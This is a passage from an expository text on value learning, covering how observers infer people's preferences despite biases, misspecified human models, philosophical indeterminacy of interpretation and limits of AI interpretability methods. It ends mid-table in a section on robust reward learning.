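Grandy's interpreter expects other people to make the mistakes he would make in their place. Engineers can give a machine a similar expectation by including common human errors in the planner, so that the machine can recognise a lapse of willpower instead of treating it as a preference. A correct model of someone's errors can make her preferences much easier to infer. But any model of a real person will be *misspecified*, meaning false in some respects, and a false model of error can leave an observer worse off than if he had inferred nothing.

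### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled how people work out one another's goals. In their model, an observer considers how someone with each possible goal would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain what the person did. They later extended this to inferring beliefs and desires together, under the name *Bayesian theory of mind*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added planning errors. Each of their hypotheses specifies what a person wants, what she believes, how random her choices are, and whether and how she discounts the future.

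The error that interested them most was *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. If a step is a day and *k* is 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so a person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes she changes her mind and takes the $100.

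Evans and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who sets off for lunch at a vegetarian café. Her route takes her past a branch of a doughnut chain, and she goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to another branch nearer home. To see how discounting explains this, suppose that a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice when she arrives and −6 a step later, when she regrets it. Lunch at the café is worth 2 on arrival and 10 a step later. With *k* at 1, her preference changes on the way:

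| Where Alice is | Value of the nearest doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At home, 3 steps from doughnuts and 6 from the café | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 | 2/7 + 10/8 = 1.54 |
| Outside the second branch, 1 step from doughnuts and 3 from the café | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3.00 | 2/4 + 10/5 = 2.50 |
| Without discounting | 4 | 12 |

Alice is *naive* because she does not foresee that she will change her mind. A *sophisticated* discounter with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. If Alice ends up with a doughnut on most days, an observer who assumes near-optimal choice will conclude that she prefers doughnuts and treat her odd route as noise. A helper who accepted this conclusion would bring her doughnuts.

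Evans and colleagues tested their method on three of a person's lunches. She ate doughnuts at two of them but took the long way round to the third, and because of that detour the method gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. When the possibility of inconsistency was left out, the same calculation made doughnuts her more likely preference. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café, though with so few people the margin of error includes an even split.

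The method does not always attribute a choice to temptation. When Evans and colleagues did not say whether Alice knew the area, people often suggested that she had not known the nearer branch was open, or that she liked the second one better. The model also ranked both explanations above temptation. Temptation fits only a narrow range of preferences, in which Alice likes the café more than doughnuts but not by enough to resist them.

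The normative assumption enters through the list of hypotheses and their prior probabilities. Evans and colleagues chose which errors to include and treated every value within set ranges as equally likely. They included no planner under which Alice pursues the opposite of what she wants, so the method never has to reject the flipped pair. They also judged the results by whether other people agreed with them, which makes the method a fairly direct application of the principle of humanity. They wanted a better standard, since human judges may share the same blind spots.

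### Mistakes that reveal what someone wants

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer who knows a person's biases can learn more about her reward function from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour. One of their examples is a driver who may or may not care about going fast. If she plans well, she merges and stays in her lane in either case, so her driving doesn't show whether she likes speed. If she is short-sighted, she begins to overtake on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't. An observer who knows she is short-sighted can therefore tell whether she likes speed.

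Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of error, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. For seven of them, at some degree of error, an observer with enough data inferred rewards more accurately than from a rational person. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. That result takes each error at its most helpful setting, and many other settings made inference harder.

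The advantage also depends on modelling the right type of bias. When Chan and colleagues modelled systematically biased people as merely noisy, the results could be worse than if the observer had ignored their behaviour and kept his prior probabilities. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noise.

Chan and colleagues had a good reason to use simulations. To find out whether a method recovers what real people want, experimenters need to know what those people want. Experimenters could ask people or watch them, but either way they would rely on assumptions about how answers and actions reflect desires. If those assumptions were wrong, the experiment would not expose the mistake.

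### Learning the planner from data

Psychologists have not catalogued every human bias, so researchers have also tried to have machines learn biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network as the planner, which takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. A machine can adjust either the network or the rewards to try to reproduce what a demonstrator did.

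As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, which they implemented by using one network for all of them. That would be a poor assumption about the learners whom Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, whose errors fade as they gain experience. It also does not exclude a planner that always minimises reward. Shah and colleagues therefore tried adding each of two further assumptions:

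- *Some rewards are known.* The machine learns the planner from 7,000 tasks in which it can see both the reward function and the demonstrator's behaviour. It then uses that planner to infer the rewards in another 1,000 tasks.
- *People are close to optimal.* The machine first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

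The tasks took place on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, five with biases such as hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward an agent would earn if it planned perfectly for the rewards that the machine had inferred:

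| How the machine obtained its planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that demonstrators were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learned it with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The version that used the near-optimal start owed nearly all its success to that start. Without it, the machine learned a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards by themselves were close to useless. Yet the version without the start was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do on new grids. It predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with the start, so choosing between the two by their predictions would have meant choosing the one with the worse rewards.

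Learning improved on the Boltzmann assumption by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, but much of that had little to do with recognising biases. When biased demonstrators were not also noisy, assuming optimality did almost as well as learning, because these demonstrators usually ended up on a good square. With noisy, naive discounters, the machine earned 77.3 per cent by assuming Boltzmann rationality and 75.8 per cent by learning from a near-optimal start. It earned 98.5 per cent when it was given the rewards for seven-eighths of the tasks and learned from those. That result is the clearest evidence that a machine can learn a systematic bias, but it depends on knowing what people wanted in most of the tasks.

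Shah and colleagues concluded that a network's planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1 per cent, about ten points more than the networks. But the same algorithm averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve demonstrators, because it did badly with noisy ones. Better networks would reduce the planning errors, but the machine would still need one of the two assumptions.

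Experiments with real people need a way to establish known rewards. Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, suggested in an interview with Shah that experimenters could pay people in lottery tickets. If someone wants a ticket at all and maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as one. Laidlaw and colleagues told participants which house to build, so their goals were known. These methods work in an experiment, but if someone assigned Martin a goal, his behaviour in the evenings would not show whether he wants to quit smoking.

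Shah also told Filan that he had become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. A useful model has to give every action a reasonable chance and make better actions more likely, and the Boltzmann formula does both. But he accepted that an observer who uses it will usually mistake a repeated error for a preference.

### Wrong about actions, information or plans

Steinhardt and Evans list several ways a mistaken model of a person can mislead an observer, even if the person is perfectly rational. The observer may be wrong about what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the blow may not be evidence of what the pilot values. An observer may also think a person could have done something that was impossible for her, and infer that she was keen to avoid it.

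Mistakes about information are probably more common. A man walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes he knew it was closed will conclude that he wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting her password and resetting it may appear to enjoy resetting it.

Long-term plans are easy to misread because most records of behaviour are short. Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull exercises in order to pass an examination on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys them will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100, and could easily score higher than one who understands her goal but makes small mistakes about how she pursues it. In that case, choosing the model that predicts best would mean choosing the one that is completely wrong about what she wants.

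Steinhardt and Evans also calculated the error that results from leaving out hyperbolic discounting. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, since finishing early is slightly better. Suppose the work has a disutility of 1 for Alice, the finished paper brings her a benefit of *R* a day later, and she discounts hyperbolically and naively, with *k* = 1. Writing today is worth *R*/2 − 1 to her, and writing tomorrow is worth *R*/3 − 1/2. If *R* is between 2 and 3, she will put the work off every day until the deadline and then do it, although the benefit of the paper is at least twice the disutility of the work.

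In the simulation, an observer who assumed that Alice chose near-optimally was very confident after six days that she cared less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally wrote it, this observer attributed the whole episode to noise and returned to roughly his original estimate. An observer who allowed for discounting never became confident that she did not care. A helper who used the near-optimal model might have cancelled the paper on day six.

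### How much error each model can tolerate

A slightly false model of a person can give a very false account of what she wants. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that this matters because nobody will ever have a perfect model. A complete account of how desires lead to actions, they say, would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology.

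Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They asked when an observer with unlimited data would find a reward function with the same best policies as the person's own, and when he would find one that ranks all possible policies in the same order:

| What the observer assumes | He finds the best policies if | He ranks all policies correctly if |
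|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | The person is perfect and, when actions tie for best, sometimes takes each of them | Nothing guarantees this |
| Boltzmann rationality | In every situation, the best actions are the ones she is most likely to take | Her choices follow the formula, even if he has the wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (the corrected form of Ziebart's method) | No simple condition is known | Her choices follow the formula, even if he has the wrong weight for randomness |

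The Boltzmann model is therefore more forgiving than it looks, because a person's mistakes need not fit its formula as long as she usually avoids them. Suppose that Ruth wants to stay dry and remembers her umbrella on 60 per cent of wet mornings. An observer who uses the model will still conclude that taking the umbrella is best for her. If she remembers on only 40 per cent, he will wrongly conclude that she prefers to leave it behind. Martin fails this condition every evening. The observer will therefore mistake a person's most regular errors for preferences, and those are the errors she most needs help with.

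None of the three models is robust to errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an observer who is nearly right about these is not guaranteed to infer nearly the right rewards, as Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies alike, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor cannot be sure of inferring a reward function closer than 0.5 to the true one, and 0.5 is roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

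A version of their example shows why. Ruth can go straight to the office or call at the market on the way, which she dislikes slightly. Her true reward is −1 for reaching the market and 0 for everything else. She discounts each step by 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. He could explain her behaviour by supposing that she gets 909 from reaching the market and −1,000 from leaving it. By his calculation, the detour is worth

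909 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −1,

so this reward function fits her choices as well as the true one. But with her real discount factor, the detour would be worth 909 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 9. A helper who used the inferred rewards with the correct discount factor would send her to the market.

Errors about the effects of actions can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions for moving around a grid that are equivalent if the floor is slippery, but if it is not, one rewards going right and the other going left. An observer who had watched someone on a slippery floor could not tell which function to use on a dry one.

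Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any set of observations, there is a possible person who differs from the observer's model by as little as we like, but whose reward function is very far from the one the observer infers. The proof gives this person biases at exactly the actions the observer saw. If she turned the wheel by 12.374 degrees, for instance, her policy might contain a tiny spike at that angle. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

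Their optimistic theorem bounds the error in the inferred reward parameters, averaged over possible sets of observations:

average squared error ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

Here *D* measures how far the person's real policy is from the assumed one, on average over the situations she meets. The number *c* measures how quickly the fit to her choices worsens as a reward function moves away from the best-fitting one. If *c* is 0.5, reducing *D* from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the limit on the error from 0.4 to 0.2. Better models of people would then reliably lead to better inferences. Hong and colleagues ran experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

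Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure, since two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. That assumption explains most of the disagreement. In Ruth's case, two very different reward functions fit her choices equally well. A positive *c* rules this out, because it means the fit gets worse in every direction away from the best-fitting function. Hong and colleagues therefore exclude by assumption the cases that Skalse and Abate use to prove their theorems.

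Both sets of theorems are correct, and which of them matters in practice depends on what else the observer knows. Few people have rewards as extreme as 909 for reaching a market and −1,000 for leaving it. If the observer could assume that no single reward was larger than 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could shift his estimate of the detour by only about 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid their worst cases, provided that the true one is still among those left. But the observer cannot infer this restriction from the behaviour he is trying to explain, so it is another normative assumption. The optimistic result also guarantees very little when *D* is large, as it is for an observer who mistakes Martin's craving for a considered choice and so is wrong about him every evening.

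### Setting limits on error instead of describing it

Some recent methods don't specify what kind of mistakes people make. Kim and colleagues assume only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option that does best in the worst case across all the reward functions that fit the evidence. They also calculate how bad that worst case is, which shows when a machine needs more information before acting. Under either method, an observer can allow for forgetfulness, temptation and biases that psychologists haven't yet described.

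The limits are hard to set. A generous limit is safe but rules out little. Suppose that earlier demonstrators have tried 100 combinations of situation and action, and a new one spends a fifth of her time on other combinations. Kim and colleagues can guarantee that observing her will narrow the set of reward functions if her limit is below 0.2/100, or 0.002, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. Observing her may still narrow the set under a looser limit, but this is not guaranteed in general. A strict limit rules out more, but if it is too strict for even one person, it can exclude the true reward function, and observing more people will not bring it back.

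## Using facts about the mind's inner workings

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who sees only what a person does. If Martin's behaviour fits both a wish to quit and a wish to smoke, the obvious next step is to look at what produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann explore this in an appendix, with an example from poker.

### One call, two algorithms

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob and has to call his bet or fold. She has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is just one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been playing very confidently.

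Alice may want to win money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice calls, and either of two short algorithms could have produced her decision (the estimate of 0.2 is invented):

| | Money algorithm | Love algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and those on the table | Bob's behaviour |
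| Estimate in this hand | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Calls if the estimate is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Decision | Call | Call |

A fold would have been just as ambiguous. In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong separately varies Alice's goal and how she estimates her chance of winning, which gives four cases. If she wanted money but judged by Bob's confidence, she would fold because she expected to lose. If she wanted Bob but judged by the cards, she would fold because she expected to win. Someone who could read her algorithm would know which case was hers.

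We might also find out what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as after she has seen Bob's cards. Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but argues that it works only because we already assume so much about how people behave. There could be an agent who wants love but acts in every situation exactly as someone who wants money would. She would not be human by our usual models of people, but no observation of her behaviour could reveal that she wants love.

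### What an observer could test inside

The best argument for looking inside the mind is that the degenerate pairs don't describe any process in anyone's head. Under the greedy pair, Martin looks up each action's score in a table that gives 1 to whatever he is about to do. Nobody thinks his brain contains such a table. The theorem allows the pair only because it places no constraints on how the brain produces behavior.

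A planner also implies what a person would do if he wanted something else. According to the indifferent pair, Martin would behave the same way whatever he wanted. An observer cannot test this by watching him, because he is never seen with a different reward function, but an observer who could change the mechanism could test it. If we change "below" to "above" in the love algorithm, Alice folds, so her decision depends on that part of the algorithm. Similarly, if weakening some state in Martin's brain made him stop throwing his cigarettes away, that would count against the indifferent pair, provided the state was his wish to quit.

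### Two agents who behave alike

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the evidence that Davidson and Lewis allow. Davidson's interpreter works out beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, whereas Lewis's may use every physical fact. Suppose that two women would act alike in every possible situation, but through different internal mechanisms. For Davidson's interpreter, any account of what one of them wants is equally good for the other.

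Lewis's answer changed. In 1974 he used the physical facts only to establish how Karl behaved and what evidence he had received. On that theory, the two women would have the same desires if they had also received the same evidence. Elliott reports that Lewis later called the 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". His later theory identifies a desire by the role an inner state typically plays in people generally, so the two women could want different things.

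Lewis had used the same idea to explain how a completely paralysed man can be in pain. His pain does not make him wince or cry out, but he is in the state that typically makes people do so. An interpreter who had only his behaviour would have no evidence of his pain. This is a strong reason to prefer Lewis's later view, although that view implies that watching someone, however long, may not be enough to find out what she wants.

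### Inner states have no labels

Alice's two algorithms are easy to tell apart because Armstrong and Mindermann gave the variables helpful names, but nothing in a brain comes labeled. They acknowledge that the method works only if the variables mean what they seem to mean.

Suppose we replace the names in the love algorithm with random strings. We can still see that it calculates a number that falls as Bob looks more confident, and that Alice calls when the number is below 0.5. If she thinks confidence signals strong cards, the number is her chance of winning, and she calls in order to lose. But if she thinks Bob is an effective bluffer, a possibility Armstrong raises, the number is her chance of losing, and she calls in order to win. The same code is consistent with opposite desires, much as the same behaviour was. If we reject the second reading because it would be silly for Alice to think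 that of Bob, we are relying on charity again.

Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of knowledge about an agent, in *Learning human preferences*:

| Kind of knowledge | What the observer knows | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | What the agent does in every situation | When she calls and when she folds |
| White-box | The algorithm, without labels | The steps that lead to a call |
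| Structured white-box | What each part of the algorithm does or means | Which part is a belief about Bob's hand and which is a preference |

Even complete access to an agent's internals gives only white-box knowledge. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide to which algorithm produces a behaviour, but not to how to label the algorithm's parts. An observer could label almost the whole algorithm "action selector", leaving "beliefs" and "preferences" as channels that only pass information along, which is nearly the same as the indifferent pair. The observer could also expand "preferences" to cover almost everything, which resembles the greedy pair. Both labellings are simpler than a sensible one because they need not specify where beliefs end and preferences begin.

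A commenter on the post replied that separating out preferences can make a description simpler. For example, when hockey teams change ends, someone who has described each team's goal separately from its skills only has to update the goal. Armstrong agreed that this was worth investigating empirically. Another commenter asked whether preferences might be something onlookers work out from many parts of the algorithm together, rather than a part of it themselves. Lewis allowed for this, since he thought that a person's whole system of beliefs and desires has content, and that it may or may not divide into smaller pieces with their own content.

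It can be hard to identify even the unlabelled algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained artificial neural networks on simple logical functions, using networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation of how they worked. Several different circuits, or subsets of a network's connected parts, could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the causes and effects inside a single network. Networks can be described in other ways too. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states. A network that did more might have fewer possible explanations, since each would have to account for more. But complete access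 does not guarantee a single explanation of even a tiny network, so an observer cannot assume that it would for a brain.

### Labelling states by what they do

Defenders of the inside view can reply that a state's causes and effects limit what it could mean. Armstrong suggests checking how Alice's number changes as she learns. Suppose Bob plays confidently and then reveals a strong hand. The next time he plays like that, the number should be lower if it is her chance of winning and higher if it is her chance of losing. It would also help to know whether the number depends on her own cards, as an estimate of her chances should.

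That test assumes that Alice learns sensibly, but Armstrong also considers a case in which she does not. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice pick "dolphin". She has a mental map of which words Bob associates with each other, and it leads her to pick "New York", perhaps because New York is on the coast. Each time she learns the right answer, the map gets worse. If we looked only at the map, we might think it recorded what Bob does not mean and conclude that she was trying to lose. But if the map is part of a larger system that is active whenever she sees Bob or thinks about what he will do, it is more plausible that she wants to win and understands him badly. In general, a mental state has fewer plausible interpretations when there is more structure around it.

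Lewis would add a comparison with other people. If a certain brain state tracks the chance of winning in most poker players, the same state in Alice may be an estimate of her chances even if it no longer responds to the cards. This helps with unusual people, but less with an AI system of a new design, which may have no population of similar systems to compare it with.

All of these replies still rely on charity or humanity to some extent. A state that changes in the right direction when new evidence arrives is a good candidate for a belief only because beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. According to Elliott, Lewis identified beliefs and desires mainly by their rational roles. But charity now applies to how a type of state works in general, so an interpreter can find a particular choice irrational. If the interpreter had identified Martin's wish to quit by its effects in many other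 situations, he might find that the wish was still active in the evening while a craving determined what Martin did. That would be evidence for the sensible pair that Martin's behaviour could not provide.

The interpreter would still have to decide whether the craving was also something Martin wanted. Armstrong therefore thinks observers must add *structural assumptions*, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a given behaviour shows a bias. He proposes starting from the partial models people make of real or imagined situations, in which they mark some outcomes as better than others. A critic replied that if Alice models Bob, her model also contains such marks, and an observer would need to know that they represent Bob's preferences and not hers. The observer would also have to decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thought they did not.

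The same critic predicted that most neuroscientists would say their models and data were not good enough for this and still would not be in ten years. Armstrong conceded that his appeal to neuroscience was, for the moment, mainly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

### AI systems as a test case

Researchers can examine an AI system far more thoroughly than a brain. Chalmers therefore proposes a new version of radical interpretation that starts from computational facts. These include a network's structure, current activity, connection strengths and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. The interpreter uses these facts to work out the system's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Chalmers thinks this is much closer to a real-life task than interpreting Karl is.

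The long-term aim is "thought logging", which would produce a running list of a system's attitudes. During a game of chess, the log might record that the system wants to win and is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move will achieve this. To label the system's states, Chalmers uses two kinds of principle. Under *information principles*, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, so a unit that becomes active when there are cats represents cats. Under *use principles*, what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use principles work better for abstract ideas but often leave their content indeterminate.

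Chalmers assessed the main methods available in early 2025:

| Method | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing: disrupt a model's activity, then restore parts of it to see which ones matter | Find and edit a "fact"; after an edit, a language model that had placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris advised flying to Rome to see it | It handles one fact at a time, and the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower" |
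| Probes: train a second program to read facts from a model's activity | Read the board from the activity of a network that plays Othello; when researchers changed a black piece to a white one in that activity, the network's moves changed to suit | Researchers must already know which facts are true in the training examples |
| Sparse auto-encoders: re-describe a model's activity with millions of units, few of them active at once | Find concepts nobody listed in advance; just under half the units seemed interpretable in a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet | They find concepts more readily than whole propositions |
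| Chain of thought: have a model write out its reasoning | Give whole propositions in ordinary language, sometimes including goals | The account is often inaccurate and leaves things out |

The most serious gap for value learning is that these methods are much better at finding something like beliefs than at finding desires. For example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

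*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that a thought log may have no uniquely correct content. If a system's attitudes are whichever ones make best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do this equally well. The log's content would then depend on choices its designers had made beforehand. The paper proposes either abandoning this view of attitudes or adding strict constraints, such as ideal rationality. Ideal rationality would be a bad constraint for interpreting human beings, because it would hide the mistakes a helper needs to find. Lewis's near-enough rationality would avoid this problem, but some incompatible sets of attitudes would still fit equally well.

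Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes cannot distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. If Ruth is carrying a borrowed painting, she may act as though it will rain while believing that it will stay dry. A probe could find a state that represents rain and guides her actions, but it could find such a state whether she believed it would rain or only accepted it. To tell the difference, we would have to see whether she still acted that way when carrying nothing valuable. Friedman and Duede think that identifying desires also requires observing behaviour in many settings, so even perfect access to a system's inner workings may not be enough to identify what it believes and wants.

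This is a good objection to studying inner states one at a time. It has less force against Lewis, whose causal roles include what a person would do after receiving different evidence. Researchers with a complete AI system can also run it repeatedly with different stakes, which they cannot do with one of Martin's evenings, and record its inner states and behaviour together.

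## Accepting several interpretations and acting on all of them

The methods so far are meant to narrow the possible interpretations of a person down to one. None succeeds without assumptions that someone could reasonably reject, and even a complete view of the brain may not rule out all but one interpretation. Some philosophers think this is not a serious problem, because two different interpretations can both be right.

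In *What is Present to the Mind?*, Davidson pointed out that air at 32° Fahrenheit is also at 0° Celsius. The two readings do not conflict, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal because it has two scales. He thought the same was true of interpretation. We use our own sentences to report Ruth's beliefs and desires, much as we use numbers to report temperatures, and more than one set of sentences may work equally well. The philosopher John Searle found it incomprehensible that two quite different interpretations of a thought could both be correct. Davidson replied that the difference lies in the sentences we use, as when we call a stick a yard long or 36 inches long.

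One of his examples is the sentence "Rome is a city in Italy". We normally take "Rome" to refer to Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of Italian cities. We could instead take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances on either scheme. But an interpreter has to stick to one scheme, because the sentence becomes false if he takes the name from one and the predicate from the other.

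In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett called the comparison with temperature a "flawed analogy". He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who agree about most of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They dismiss different parts of her behaviour as noise, so their predictions sometimes differ. In the most serious case, Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett thought that if both have good records over the years, and neither can improve by studying the other's successes, there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. He still allowed that some interpretations are wrong, such as one that can explain why Ella fired a gun only by supposing that she mistook the bullets for chocolates.

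Davidson answered that differing predictions don't prove that two people ascribe different attitudes to Ella. Predicting what she will do also requires a theory of how people act on their attitudes, and the two people may hold different theories. This reply may protect his view that attitudes are real, but it does not help Ella's sister, who has to decide whether to stay with her tonight.

Lewis was much less tolerant of rival interpretations. In 1974 he accepted two mild kinds of indeterminacy. Two grammars might divide Karl's sentences differently but give each whole sentence the same meaning. And if no interpretation satisfied every principle perfectly, several compromises might be equally good. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this,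 he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

Lewis called this a credo, and no example could refute it, since he would treat any example as a reason to look for another principle. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three charitable people with different beliefs, desires and evidence would each interpret the same woman differently, so a principle of charity may not single out one interpretation. Still, the credo was a good guide in Karl's case. The interpretation on which Karl hopes a swindler will burn his gift plainly isn't another way of writing down the same facts, and Lewis later added a constraint that excludes it. But a helper has to act before philosophers have found all the constraints, and Martin's desires may be so confused that only compromises are available.

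### When a second interpretation does no harm

In value learning, we can test whether two interpretations are equivalent, like two temperature scales, by asking whether a helper would act the same way using either one.

Changing the scale of a reward function passes this test. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes Davidson's example: if the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three alternatives, then −17, −2 and 13 do too. The second set comes from multiplying the first by 15 and subtracting 32. Suppose the alternatives are an evening at home, a film and a concert. On both scales, Ruth likes the concert best and is indifferent between the film and a coin toss between the other two, because the film's value is halfway between theirs. A helper that books her evenings would make the same bookings on either scale.

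Reversing the sign fails the test because a helper would hide Martin's cigarettes on the sensible interpretation and protect them on the flipped one. By contrast, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change whether anyone wears a coat, because 0° Celsius and 32° Fahrenheit are the same temperature.

It matters whether high scores in the reward function mark what Martin wants or what he wants to avoid, because a helper that maximises reward takes only the reward function from the decomposition and ignores the planner. A reversed sign would be only a change of notation if everyone who used the function knew to aim for low scores, just as a thermometer on which bigger numbers meant colder air would be usable by anyone who knew how it worked.

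These cases suggest that indeterminacy about what someone wants is harmless when one available action is nearly best on every remaining interpretation, even if the best action differs between them. Davidson found that he consistently called some objects green that other people called blue. Either he was wrong about their colour or he used the words differently, and there might be no way to decide which. If he asked for a green cushion, a shop assistant could bring one that everybody calls green, which would be right in both cases. The assistant would have a problem only if the last cushion in the shop was one that Davidson called green and other people called blue.

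Whether indeterminacy is harmless therefore depends on the decision and the options. Potential shaping made no difference to Ruth's walk to work until the council moved the park gate. Ella's sister can stay the night without knowing which of Brown and Jones is right, because she loses little by staying if it is Jones. The criterion applies both when the helper lacks evidence and when there is no fact to find, although more evidence could help only in the first case.

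### Keeping every reward function that fits

Lazzati and Metelli offer a way to calculate how harmful the remaining indeterminacy is. Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits the evidence and act as if it were true, without estimating how badly this could turn out. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Turn each piece of evidence into a limit on the person's reward function. If she preferred one journey to another, for example, discard every reward function on which the other is worth more.
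2. Keep the set 𝓡 of all reward functions that satisfy every limit.
3. For each option *x* and each reward function *R* in the set, work out the loss *L*(*R*, *x*). When the task is to choose a policy, this is how far *x* would fall short of the best policy if *R* were the true reward function.
4. Choose the option whose greatest loss is smallest. That loss is

min over *x* of max over *R* in 𝓡 of *L*(*R*, *x*).

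Lazzati and Metelli call this number the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. If it is close to zero, the indeterminacy is harmless for that decision. An earlier approach tested only whether all the remaining reward functions were equivalent for the task, so it treated a trivial difference the same as a disastrous one.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves one kind of problem, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest strengths of preference, *M* and *m*, among the remaining reward functions. It then reports the midpoint, (*M* + *m*)/2, which can be wrong by at most (*M* − *m*)/2. With limited data, there is a high probability that the error is no more than the uninformativeness plus a small margin. Halving that margin takes up to about four times as much data.

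This guarantee holds only if some reward function stays strictly within all the limits. That rules out assuming that any demonstrator is perfect, since nobody can do better than the best possible policy. Somebody therefore has to specify how far each demonstrator may fall short of that policy, as in the method of Kim and colleagues.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the algorithm with a simulated driver on a three-lane road scattered with balls, squares and triangles, which she valued at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm did not know these values. It received one demonstration and five comparisons, and had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The results were:

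| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True strength of preference | 0.39 |
| Range that the evidence allowed | −0.62 to 1.02 |
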